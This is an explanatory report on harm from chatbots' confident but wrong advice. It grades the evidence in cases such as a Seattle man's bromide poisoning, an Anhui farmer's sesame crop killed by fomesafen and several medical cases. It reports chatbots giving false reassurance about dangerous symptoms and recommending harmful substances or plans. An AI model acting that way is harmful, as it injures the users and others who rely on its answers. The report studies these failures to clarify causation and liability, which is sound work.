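# Harm from confident but wrong chatbot advice: cases, causes and liability

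## What happens when someone acts on a chatbot's advice

A chatbot is a program, built on a language model, that answers questions in conversation. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general assistants, which their companies offer for any question. Other chatbots do one job for one business, such as answering an airline's customers. People now ask general assistants questions they once took to a doctor, an agronomist or an accountant, and they often get useful answers. Sometimes they get a confident error, a wrong answer stated without any sign of doubt. A few people who act on such an error lose their health, their savings or a crop.

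More than one company may help produce a chatbot's answer. The model maker trains the language model and usually offers a general assistant that runs on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is a business that provides a chatbot to its own customers, often using another company's model.

### How a language model produces an answer

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its maker trains it on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web, adjusting billions of internal values until the predictions fit what people wrote. Further training steers the model towards replies that people find helpful. To answer a question, the chatbot picks a likely next word, adds it to the conversation and repeats until the reply is complete.

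*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions that most users never see. One is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation to set the tone and rule out certain behaviour. The other is retrieval, in which the program searches the web for documents that match the question, pastes them into the text, and has the model write its answer from them.

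Suppose a grower asks how much of a weedkiller to mix into ten litres of water. The training text contains thousands of product labels, so the model has learned to answer with a quantity, a unit, a volume of water and an instruction to spray in calm weather. The number will probably be right if the figure for this product appeared often in training. If it appeared rarely or never, some number is still the most probable, and the model states it in the same wording and tone. A person who did not know would probably slow down or check the label. A model can also express doubt, but only where its training has made such words likely, and it may express none when the number is unreliable. Retrieval makes a correct answer more likely because it can add the label to the text the model is working from, but the model can still misreport the label.

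Polish is poor evidence that an answer is right. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, finance professor Pawan Jain adds that an answer can be correct in general but wrong for the person asking, because a tax bill depends on details that never came up in the conversation.

### The four links between an answer and a loss

Harm from wrong chatbot advice requires four steps: the chatbot gives the advice, the user believes it, the user acts on it, and a loss results. The sequence can stop at any step, and each step needs a different kind of evidence.

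The allegations in a lawsuit from July 2026 show all four. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI over advice he says he got from GPT-4o, a model the company has since retired. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), Winters alleges that he asked about recurrent dizzy spells and ChatGPT recommended limiting his movement and staying at home. When he later asked about tenderness in his groin, he says, ChatGPT replied that it was probably nothing dangerous. He says he was in hospital the next day with a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking the lung's arteries, and that doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it.

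The evidence for the first link is the transcript. It has to include the user's questions as well as the replies, because a reply can be a fair answer to a question that left out a crucial symptom. The developer and the user may then share responsibility. Testing the chatbot later is a weak substitute for the transcript, because companies withdraw models and the same model may word its answer differently on a second try.

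It is harder to document whether a person believed the advice. Winters says that the early replies included advice to see a medical professional and that later ones did not. If the transcript confirms this, he had less and less reason to doubt the chatbot as the months went on. If the warnings had continued to the end, OpenAI could more easily argue that he should have known not to rely on it. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 44 percent of adults were not too confident, or not at all confident, that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot.

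Then the user has to act because of the answer, and people have mixed motives. Someone who dreads hospitals might have stayed at home regardless of the chatbot's answer. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri made a similar point in response to Winters, objecting to accounts that treat chatbots "as the whole story behind people's medical decisions". The objection is reasonable in general, but whether it applies to a particular case depends on the facts. The action may also be an omission. Jain imagines a 63-year-old, Suzy, who asks a chatbot when to claim her state pension, gets a calm and well-organised answer, and never rings a financial planner. Although she has done nothing rash, she could be harmed by not making that call.

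Chatbot advice can also put someone other than the user at risk. OpenAI estimated that its US users sent over 40 million messages a week about somebody else's healthcare in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. A child or an elderly parent may be harmed without having seen the answer or any warning attached to it.

The last link is causation in the ordinary sense, which depends on whether the loss would have happened anyway. Clots also form in people who move about normally, so a court would want to know whether Winters's clot had begun to form before he took the advice, and whether an earlier visit to a doctor would have caught it. In farming, drought or disease might explain the loss instead, and in investing, a general fall in the market might.

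Good advice can lead to benefit through the same steps. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis, meaning dangerously high blood pressure, and a possible stroke. The mother checked her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered 95 percent of the vision in the affected eye. OpenAI chose the story, so it can't show how typical her case is, but any tally of harm that leaves out cases like hers will mislead.

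### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when the possible loss is large, hard to reverse, or visible only after it is too late to act. A retired couple's savings are a large amount to lose, and spraying a field can't be undone. Jain points out that if Suzy moved money between retirement accounts on a chatbot's suggestion, her Medicare premiums could rise two years later.

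People usually notice mistakes and correct them, and the biggest obstacle to this is a delay before the mistake shows. A cook who follows a bad recipe finds out that evening and trusts the chatbot a little less next time. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after paying for it, such as a mechanic's diagnosis. Jain puts financial advice in this class. A tax mistake may not come to light until an audit, and until then the user has reason to think the advice was good and may go back for more.

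The stakes depend on the decision a person is making and can't be judged from the question alone. How many painkillers a person may take in a day is a routine question from a healthy adult but a dangerous one from someone with liver disease, even though both might word it the same way.

### How many people ask, and why

About half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*. Pew changed the wording of the question between 2024 and 2026.

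Health is the best-measured use. In June 2026 Pew Research Center, an independent polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults about eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34 percent ever use one for at least one of those reasons. KFF, which designed and paid for its own poll, asked a stricter question in May and found that 29 percent use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years earlier. The two results agree well, given the difference in wording.

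OpenAI's counts are larger because they cover the world. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, did so in a given week. By July the company's weekly figure had passed 300 million, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Only OpenAI can see the messages behind these numbers, and it has a commercial interest in looking indispensable. Even if the true numbers were much lower, a small error rate would affect many people.

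People mostly cite convenience as their reason for using chatbots for health information. In Pew's survey, 28 percent of all adults said they use chatbots to get health information quickly, 22 percent to get it at little or no cost, and 15 percent to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A wrong answer can keep people in this last group from seeing a doctor when they need one. A minority use AI because they have trouble getting care. Among people who used AI for health information, KFF found that 19 percent named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason and 18 percent named having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment.

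OpenAI emphasizes access more, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. It reports that seven in ten US health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm, but messages spread evenly around the clock would put more than six in ten there. It also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a hospital. That is a small part of the traffic, even allowing for growth since late 2025, given that messages about other people's health alone number 40 million a week. In Pew's data, 48 percent of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28 percent of lower-income adults. The typical user seems to be someone who could see a doctor but finds it quicker to ask a chatbot.

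Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports an August 2026 Gallup study run with Edward Jones, a firm that sells financial advice. Of the Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 18 percent had used AI tools. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so that is about one adult in seven. The share was 21 percent among people the study classed as financially stressed and 15 percent among the financially fulfilled. Among the stressed guidance-seekers, 14 percent had worked with a professional adviser, compared with 60 percent of the fulfilled. Only 3 percent of US adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. OpenAI says that more than 200 million users a month ask ChatGPT about finance, according to The Next Web.

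Nobody has a good estimate of how many farmers use AI. AgWired's *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm* (2026) reports that 75 percent of farmers and ranchers surveyed by MorganMyers, a farm marketing and PR firm, have used tools like ChatGPT or Gemini to support their operations. Farming Portal's *2026 State of the Farm Report Examines Early AI Use* gives a figure of 14 percent from a survey the same year by Bushel, a farm software company. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since having ever tried ChatGPT is a much lower bar than using AI tools on the farm today, and the two firms may have reached very different farmers. I would put more weight on what the surveys found about use and trust. Among the larger farms in Bushel's survey that use AI, half use it for business or financial analysis and a quarter for agronomy or predicting yields. Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows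 farmers split on AI use in the fields* reports that only 24 percent of the farmers MorganMyers surveyed trust AI recommendations for their business even somewhat.

### What the chatbot stands in for

Before chatbots, a person with the same question would have searched the web, opened a book or asked a professional. These alternatives differ in ways that affect whether an error gets caught and what happens if it doesn't.

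| | Shows its sources | Asks questions back | Answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Yes, the results are the sources | No | Rarely; each page has its own publisher |
| Reference book | Usually, and it names an author | No | Mostly through reputation, seldom in court |
| Licensed adviser | If the client asks | Yes, as part of the job | Yes, to the client and to a regulator |
| General assistant | Sometimes | Sometimes | Largely unsettled |

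Someone using a search engine can see whether a dosage comes from a manufacturer or from a stranger on a forum. A general assistant merges the pages into a single answer in a uniform tone, so the user has to follow the links to tell the sources apart. The citations can also be wrong. Sadeddine and colleagues note that models have attributed invented statements to real sources and invented sources outright.

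Chatbots have become more like professionals in asking questions back. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models are more likely than earlier ones to ask follow-up questions, look things up and hedge. OpenAI has also begun to collect users' background information directly. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that US users could connect their medical records, and a finance feature lets ChatGPT read a user's balances, investments and debts. A doctor still has the advantage of being able to examine the patient and knowing to ask about things the patient doesn't realize matter.

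The third column has changed least. A patient whose doctor gives careless advice can sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, and can complain to a body that can revoke the doctor's licence. Certified financial planners have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interests. The planners' certifying body, in its summary of Morga (2026), *Some US Adults Are Using AI For Financial Guidance*, argues that AI cannot fulfil this duty because it lacks a complete understanding of a person's finances and goals. The body represents a profession that competes with chatbots, and its argument is getting weaker as users connect their financial accounts to them. A better reason is that a chatbot has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. Any remedy has to come from a company, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never substitute for medical care.

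The accountability gap is the difference between the remedies available after bad advice from a professional and after the same advice from a chatbot. The term covers only remedies; professionals also give wrong advice, and suing them is slow and uncertain. The gap doesn't affect all users equally. Someone who would otherwise have called a planner, as Suzy might have, gives up a claim against that planner without noticing. People with no adviser within reach lose no such claim, so in their case it is fairer to compare the chatbot's advice with a guess or a relative's advice.

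## Chemicals and farming: establishing what was said and what it caused

To decide who should pay for bad advice, someone has to establish what the chatbot wrote and what the advice caused. Press accounts are often unreliable on both points, as two cases involving chemicals show. A man in Seattle poisoned himself with a substitute for table salt after consulting ChatGPT. His doctors measured the poison in his blood but never saw the conversation. A farmer in eastern China sprayed his sesame according to a chatbot's plan and found the crop withered the next day. A reporter read that conversation, but the press accounts mention no laboratory test of the plants.

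### Testing a reported case

A claim that spread on Chinese social media in June 2026 shows why an investigator needs the complete chat log. According to the claim, Doubao, a general assistant from ByteDance, had misidentified a mushroom, and the user who ate it had fallen ill. Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin group, responded by quoting from the reply, as 张 reported in *抖音副总裁回应“豆包误判蘑菇致用户中毒”* (2026). Doubao had named an edible species, the shaggy ink cap. According to Li, the same reply warned that people very easily confuse it with a highly poisonous lookalike, and strongly advised against eating it if it came from the wild. If his quotations are fair, the user ignored a warning that the widely shared claim left out. But Li works for the company, and either he or an aggrieved user could quote selectively.

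The log should come with the product name, model version and date, because a user's recollection that "the AI" told him something doesn't identify which system gave the answer. One brand may run several models in the same month, and a paid version may answer differently from the free one. Turning on web search can also change the answer.

An investigator who knows which model was used can ask it the same questions again, including the earlier turns of the conversation, since these affect the reply. A single try proves little because the replies vary. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in twenty, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) that ten tries will all come back clean. A tester needs 59 clean tries in a row to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in twenty. Getting the dangerous answer on a later try is useful evidence when no log survives, but it shows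 only that the model could have given that answer at the time, not that it did.

The investigator then needs physical evidence to check for other possible causes of the injury. A blood test or a leaf sample can identify the chemical. In a field, a strip that the sprayer missed is nearly as useful, because if the plants on it are healthy, drought or disease is unlikely to have killed the ones beside it.

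What the person would have done without the chatbot is usually the hardest thing to establish. Old receipts, earlier searches and habits from past seasons all help. It also helps to ask what the nearest alternative source would have told them, because if a shopkeeper would have given the same advice, asking the chatbot left them no worse off. An investigator should also separate the plan from its details, since someone may settle on a risky plan alone and get only one ingredient of it from the chatbot.

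Cases differ most in how good the record of the conversation is, and it helps to grade them by it.

| Grade | Record of the conversation | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| A | A complete log, with date and model version, open to both sides | The exact wording of the questions and answers |
| B | A log that a reporter or doctor has read and quoted in part | The main content of the answer, though perhaps not every caution in it |
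| C | Screenshots or quotations that one side selected | That those words appeared |
| D | The user's memory, as told to someone with a professional duty to record it | That the user believes a chatbot played a part |
| E | A retelling with no traceable origin | A lead to follow up |

The mushroom story gets a C, based on the company's account of it. A news story can't earn a higher grade than the record it draws on, however many outlets repeat it. The grade covers only the evidence of what the chatbot wrote. Evidence of the injury and its cause needs to be judged separately. The Seattle case, for example, has very strong evidence of the injury but weak evidence of the conversation.

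### The bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. *His psychosis was a mystery* (Dolan, 2025) places the hospital in Seattle. The man was very thirsty but suspicious of any water the staff offered. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there and had tried to escape. The doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug.

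The man's blood tests gave an anion gap of −21, which made no sense. Blood carries equal amounts of positive and negative charge, and doctors check the balance by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium. The result, called the anion gap, is normally somewhat above zero because the calculation leaves out other negative ions. The man's sodium was 141, his chloride 126 and his bicarbonate 36. The chloride reading was well above the normal range of 98 to 108, but it was false. The hospital's laboratory measures chloride with an electrode that also responds to bromide when there is a great deal of it, so the test had counted bromide as chloride.

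With advice from poison-control staff, the doctors ruled out two other explanations for the strange gap and diagnosed bromism, an illness caused by too much bromide. A more specific test later put his bromide level at 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the normal maximum of 7.3. During three weeks in hospital, his blood results returned to normal and his psychosis lifted. Two weeks after he left, he was still stable without medication.

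The evidence that bromide poisoned the man is about as firm as such evidence gets. He also ate an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet and was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. A lack of B12 can disturb the mind too, so it may have contributed to his psychosis. But his drug and alcohol tests were normal, and doctors have known for a century that bromide can cause psychosis. In the early 1900s, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide, it may have contributed to as many as 8 percent of psychiatric admissions.

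The diagnosis also didn't depend on anything the man said about ChatGPT. According to the case report, the doctors suspected bromism from his blood results, and he explained himself only after he had begun to recover. Psychiatric Times (2025) reverses this order, saying the laboratory findings did not point to bromism until the long exposure came to light. The case report is the better source because the doctors who treated him wrote it.

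He told them he had read about the harm table salt (sodium chloride) does and had noticed that all the advice concerned sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide he bought online. He did this after consulting ChatGPT and reading that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", as Eichenberger and colleagues put it.

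That clause is the only evidence about the advice, and its grade is D. The doctors had no access to the log and acknowledge that they will never know for certain what the man read. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. The wording leaves it unclear whether ChatGPT mentioned cleaning or the doctors added it as the most likely context for such an answer.

The doctors tried to reproduce the exchange by asking ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This shows that the model readily offered bromide as a substitute for chloride. It is weaker evidence of what happened in the man's conversation, because the doctors' question, as they describe it, didn't mention food. Bromide often can replace chloride in a chemistry laboratory, so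 the answer would be correct there. If the man asked a similar question, the reply's only fault was that it didn't ask what the substitute was for, but if he said he wanted to put it on food, the same answer would have been a dangerous error.

Most retellings assume the worse of these possibilities, that ChatGPT recommended eating sodium bromide. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, reprints the case report under a heading in which ChatGPT "reportedly suggests" sodium bromide, leading to the poisoning. The subheading of Newser's *Maybe Don't Use ChatGPT for Health Advice* (2025) describes the man as "likely advised" that the chemical was an alternative to table salt. In August 2026, TechSpot reported without qualification that he asked ChatGPT for substances that could replace salt and that sodium bromide was one of its suggestions. No one outside the conversation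 knows what he asked. It would matter a great deal in court whether he read that two chemicals are interchangeable or was advised to eat one of them.

OpenAI has not clarified what ChatGPT's reply contained. When a reporter asked about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. The terms may affect who is responsible, but they aren't evidence of what the reply said. OpenAI also said at the time that its safety teams were working to reduce such risks and training its products to prompt people to seek professional advice, a comment repeated in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

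The man seems to have decided to give up chloride before he asked ChatGPT how. He distilled his own water and already kept several strict dietary rules, so without a chatbot he would probably have tried something odd, though perhaps harmless. He was unlikely to think of sodium bromide on his own, and Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned it to someone looking for a salt substitute. ChatGPT therefore probably supplied the chemical for a plan he already had. It is fair to say that ChatGPT contributed to the harm, and the case report's title, which uses "influenced by", makes no stronger claim.

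### The sesame field

The farmer, a 67-year-old surnamed Wu, lives in Chuzhou in Anhui province. For more than a year, he had been asking a chatbot when to fertilise and spray. He was sceptical at first but came to trust it after a long run of good answers.

According to 愛傳媒's *全都問、全部信 陸農夫照著AI噴農藥 150畝芝麻枯死* (2026), Wu asked the chatbot on 10 July 2026 how to kill the weeds in his rice. He then asked about weeds and insects in his sesame, and later requested a complete plan that he could apply by drone. The chatbot produced a full weed and insect programme for 100 mu of sesame (a mu is a Chinese unit of about a sixth of an acre). Wu mixed the chemicals and had them sprayed over 150 mu, roughly 10 hectares or 25 acres. By the next day the seedlings had withered. Wu said the weeds also died, but more slowly than the sesame.

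The evidence for the advice is graded B. Wu took his story to Litchi News, a Chinese outlet, whose reporter went through the conversation. 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) reprints the outlet's report, which names the four chemicals in the plan and mentions small print at the top of the chat warning that answers may contain errors and need checking. Wu said he had never noticed the warning.

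English-language coverage lost the chemicals in translation. The second row of this table is the one that matters.

| In the chat log | Correct English name | Kills | As TechSpot gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 高效氟吡甲禾灵 | haloxyfop-P-methyl | grasses | "flupyrimethalin" |
| 氟磺胺草醚 | fomesafen | broadleaf weeds | "flusulfasulfaether", explained as flufenacet |
| 噻虫嗪 | thiamethoxam | insects | "thiamethoxazine" |
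| 甲维盐 | emamectin benzoate | insects, mainly caterpillars | "methyl salt" |

Three of the English names in the last column don't belong to any chemical. Flufenacet is a real herbicide, but a different one. TechSpot got the story from the technology site Tom's Hardware, which got it from the Taiwanese outlet CTWANT, and along the way a literal translation of the Chinese name seems to have become the name of the wrong product. Strip-Till Farmer, a trade publication, repeated the error to growers. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* gave the right names in English.

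#### Why fomesafen kills sesame

Fomesafen blocks an enzyme that plants need to make chlorophyll. The half-finished material builds up in the leaf and turns into a compound that produces highly reactive forms of oxygen in sunlight. These rupture the cell membranes, and the leaf browns and dries out. Damage can appear within a day. HRAC (2024), the industry committee that classifies herbicides by how they work, puts chemicals that block this enzyme in group 14. The American label in EPA's *Foma 2.0 Herbicide* (2022) lists fomesafen under that number.

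This process works the same way in weeds and crops. Soybeans survive because they break fomesafen down before it does much harm, which many broadleaf weeds can't do. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant and lacks the soybean's protection. A pesticide dealer near Wu told the Litchi reporter that fomesafen was a soybean herbicide and that nobody should spray it on sesame. An agricultural technician added that farmers use it in some other crops, but only by aiming it at the weeds rather than spraying the whole field.

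Where the spray lands matters particularly for sesame. Grichar, Dotray and Langham sprayed herbicides at the base of sesame plants in Texas field trials between 2006 and 2010, and found the most injury where the spray covered 15 centimetres of the main stem (*Sesame (Sesamum indicum) Response to Postemergence-directed Herbicide Applications*). A drone flying over seedlings sprays the entire plant. A competent adviser would have stopped at Wu's last request, for a plan suited to a drone, because it ruled out the only way of applying the chemical that might have spared some of the crop.

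Haloxyfop, the plan's other herbicide, was a reasonable choice for sesame. It blocks an enzyme that grasses need to make fats, but hardly affects the version in broadleaf plants. American growers use two herbicides that work the same way, sethoxydim and clethodim, on sesame. The pairing in Wu's plan would suit soybeans, where haloxyfop would kill the grasses and fomesafen the broadleaf weeds. The plan looks like a soybean recipe with the name of the crop changed, although that is a guess. Because haloxyfop was a sound choice, the mistake with fomesafen would have been harder to spot.

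The mix-up with flufenacet matters because it makes a credible story look doubtful. Flufenacet is a group 15 herbicide. This group stops young shoots from growing, and farmers apply flufenacet mostly to the soil, so it would be an unlikely cause of a standing crop browning overnight. *Response of Sesame to Selected Herbicides Applied Early in the Growing Season* (Grichar, Baughman and colleagues, 2018) reports that two other group 15 herbicides, acetochlor and S-metolachlor, caused 0 to 1 percent injury when applied before sesame seedlings had come up. A reader who checked the English version against the science might have dismissed the case, and a sesame grower would have learned from it to avoid the wrong product.

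#### Cause, product and loss

Fomesafen fits the symptoms better than anything else in the tank. Haloxyfop takes a week or more to kill even a grass, and the two insecticides would not be expected to kill a field of seedlings. Drought and disease don't kill plants overnight, or kill the weeds along with the crop.

The reports don't give the dose, which matters because drones spray a concentrated mixture in little water. They also don't rule out residue from an earlier job in the drone's tank, or a mislabelled bottle. According to The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026), technicians inspected the fields afterwards. The Litchi report includes a technician's comment on the chemical but doesn't mention a visit, so the inspection may have been added in retelling. Even so, the case for fomesafen is strong, because an expert who knew only what was in the tank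 could have predicted the result.

When Wu went back to the chatbot and demanded an explanation, it agreed that fomesafen had killed the sesame. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because his question now included the fact that the crop had died, and a model can easily pick the most likely cause from a list of four once it has been told that one of them is responsible. But the exchange does suggest that the system could connect fomesafen with damage to sesame and failed to do so when it would have been useful.

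Hardly anyone has identified the product, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* lists the system and model as not publicly confirmed. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), a post by a Guizhou television channel, is the exception. It names Doubao but gives no source. The post relays reporting by an Anhui outlet whose own item the day before, 安徽视讯's *ai支招除草致150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), doesn't name the product. One unsourced mention is not enough to attribute the loss to a company. Without a confirmed product, nobody outside the company can rerun Wu's three questions on the right model.

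Customer service at the company, which the reports also leave anonymous, said that its AI has no knowledge base of its own and assembles answers from public information on the internet. It promised to find out which source was responsible. The source would show whether the chatbot repeated a web page's mistaken recommendation of fomesafen for sesame or made the mistake itself, using a page about soybeans. Litchi News had heard nothing further when it published.

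It is clearer in Wu's case than in the Seattle case what would have happened without the chatbot. The dealer near him knew fomesafen was wrong for sesame. Anhui runs a telephone line, 12316, on which agricultural staff answer questions about pesticides, and township technicians will visit a field. Any of them would very probably have stopped him. He could still have made some other mistake, but it is hard to see how he would have made this one, since only the plan connected fomesafen with his sesame.

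Someone presumably sold Wu the fomesafen, though, and it should have come with a label listing the crops it is for. Zhang Xin, a lawyer quoted by 愛傳媒, said that responsibility could depend on whether the seller explained which crops it was for, whether Wu read the label, and how prominently the platform warned him. Later sections cover how a court might divide the loss. For causation, it is enough that the loss would not have happened without the advice, even if the advice alone would not have caused it.

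The 150,000 yuan loss is an estimate. It works out at exactly 1,000 yuan per mu, and a figure that round is probably the expected value of the harvest. A proper calculation would subtract the costs Wu avoided, such as harvesting, and anything he earned by replanting. It might also have to add something for fomesafen left in the soil. The agriculture department of Heilongjiang, in China's far north-east, advises growers not to plant rice, maize, potatoes, vegetables and some other crops within a year of a heavy dose of the chemical (黑龙江省农业农村厅, *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, 2025). Anhui is much warmer, so fomesafen may break down sooner there, but a replacement crop would still have been risky.

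### What incident databases record

Both cases now have entries in public databases, which researchers and journalists use to look for patterns. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database largely from press reports. Its careful sesame entry names fomesafen, converts the area correctly and attributes the finding to the technicians. The three reports it cites all go back to the interview Wu gave Litchi News, so they are not independent evidence. One of them, IT之家's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), credits Litchi in its opening line.

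The same page also displays machine-translated headlines that contradict the entry. One changes IT之家's 150 mu to 150 acres, which makes the field six times as large, and another has "hundreds of acres". The error is easy to catch, because a loss of 150,000 yuan over 150 acres would be only about 165 yuan per mu.

The mistake appears uncorrected in both the title and the text of the OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories and identify which ones count as incidents. The summary also presents as fact Wu's complaint that the chatbot failed to give adequate warnings, and it omits the small print. The page carries notices that the text is AI-generated and doesn't represent the organisation's official views, but someone who downloads thousands of entries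 to analyse them is unlikely to read each notice.

The AI Incident Database uses a standard sentence to record who developed a system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Its entry for the sesame loss lists Wu as having "deployed" the chatbot that ruined his crop, though in ordinary usage he was a customer. A researcher who counted deployers to see which kinds of business cause harm would therefore include some victims in the count.

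Databases like these are good for showing that a type of failure can happen. A model maker could use the sesame entry to test whether its own chatbot recommends soybean herbicides for other crops. A doctor who has read about the bromide case may think to ask a confused patient what he has been reading. The entries also preserve links to news stories that might otherwise disappear.

The database entries can't show how often such incidents happen. The bromide poisoning is incident 1166 and the sesame loss is incident 1654, so the database added fewer than 500 entries between the two, covering AI of every kind. Given how many people ask chatbots about health alone, the true number of harmful answers was almost certainly larger. A rise in entries from one year to the next might mean more harm, more users or more interest from newspapers.

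Cases also have to be newsworthy to enter the databases. Wu's crop died overnight, the cause was identifiable, and he was angry enough to call a reporter. A farmer whose chatbot recommends slightly too little nitrogen harvests a bit less and blames the weather. Across many farms, such losses could easily exceed 150,000 yuan without appearing in any database. The databases also omit good advice, including the useful answers Wu got in the year before July.

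### Testing farm advice

Measuring how often a chatbot gives wrong farm advice requires asking it a fixed set of questions and having agronomists mark every answer, including the good ones. Asaf Tzachor and colleagues published an early version of such a test in *Nature Food*, using GPT to write technical advice for cassava farmers in Nigeria. They found enough shortcomings to recommend that human experts stay involved in designing and checking such systems. The models they tested are several generations old, so their findings can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot gives wrong advice about herbicides in December 2026.

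According to UC Weed Science's *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions*, from the University of California's farm advisory service, about 570 million small and medium-sized farms worldwide need training. Where training is hard to get, people turn to ChatGPT. Growers who have neither a knowledgeable dealer nor a hotline like 12316 could be better off with a chatbot, even one with a noticeable error rate. Wu could have phoned an expert, so his case is a poor guide to theirs.

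In *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter*, an article for the agricultural research network CGIAR, Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026) contrast two ways to build a chatbot for farming. A developer can plug an existing chatbot into a farm-advice app, or build one from local soil data, climate patterns and farmers' own knowledge. The three argue that designing the system with farmers makes it more reliable. This is plausible, since a model trained mostly on the web has little information about a particular district. But to show that more reliable answers benefit farmers, a study would have to find that those using the app get better harvests or lower costs than similar farmers without it. Such a comparison would also pick up small losses that newspapers don't report.

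Pesticide advice is one of the easier areas in which to make a purpose-built adviser safer than a general assistant, because regulators approve each product for particular crops and the label lists them. The adviser could look up every chemical in its draft answer, check it against the crop the farmer has named, and withhold any combination that the label doesn't allow. This check would have removed fomesafen from Wu's plan, and haloxyfop would have needed checking in the same way.

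## Medicine: advice that delayed care or replaced it

Medical advice from a chatbot can do harm in two ways. The chatbot can give false reassurance, telling someone that a dangerous situation is safe, so that they delay getting help. It can also recommend something that harms them directly, as may have happened with the bromide.

The distinction affects how to judge the cause of harm. When a chatbot falsely reassures someone, the illness does the harm, and anyone judging the case has to estimate how much of that harm earlier treatment would have prevented. When the chatbot recommends something harmful, they have to decide whether following the advice caused the injury, much as with the herbicide on the sesame.

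Five cases are documented well enough to compare. The last column of the table grades the record of each conversation on the same scale as before, where B is a log that a doctor or reporter read and C is quotations that one side chose.

| Case | Chatbot | Advice, as reported or alleged | What the person did | Outcome | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss patient, published 2024 | ChatGPT 3.5 | Disturbed vision after a heart procedure usually passes | Waited about 24 hours | Full recovery | B |
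| Sam Nelson, May 2025 | GPT-4o | A dangerous mix of drugs | Took drugs | Death | C |
| Scott Winters, June and July 2025 | GPT-4o | Rest in a recliner; a tender groin is not dangerous | Stayed at home for five weeks | Near-fatal lung clots | C |
| David Rosenthal, 2025 | ChatGPT | Which medicines to take, and how much | Ignored his doctor | Hospital stay for mental illness | C at best |
| Bowen Wan, January and February 2026 | GPT-4o | Come off her epilepsy medicine | Stopped it and hid this from doctors | Death | B |

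All five people used ChatGPT. It is the most popular general assistant, so this says little about whether its rivals are safer.

### The Swiss patient

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had episodes of double vision in the days after a catheter ablation, a procedure that scars small areas of heart tissue to stop an irregular heartbeat. Clots can form afterwards and travel to the brain. If one blocks the blood supply only briefly, the patient has a transient ischaemic attack (TIA). The symptoms pass, but a full stroke may follow, and the risk is highest in the first few days.

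The man first contacted the specialist who had done the procedure. The specialist called the symptoms harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to an emergency department if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT instead. He already suspected a stroke, and he later told his doctors he had hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip.

He asked ChatGPT, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" ChatGPT said it was, and listed medication, changes in blood pressure and stimulation of nearby nerves as possible causes. It advised him to tell his doctor, then added that in most cases the problem would go away by itself within a short time. The published excerpt of the reply doesn't mention stroke. He was relieved and stayed at home.

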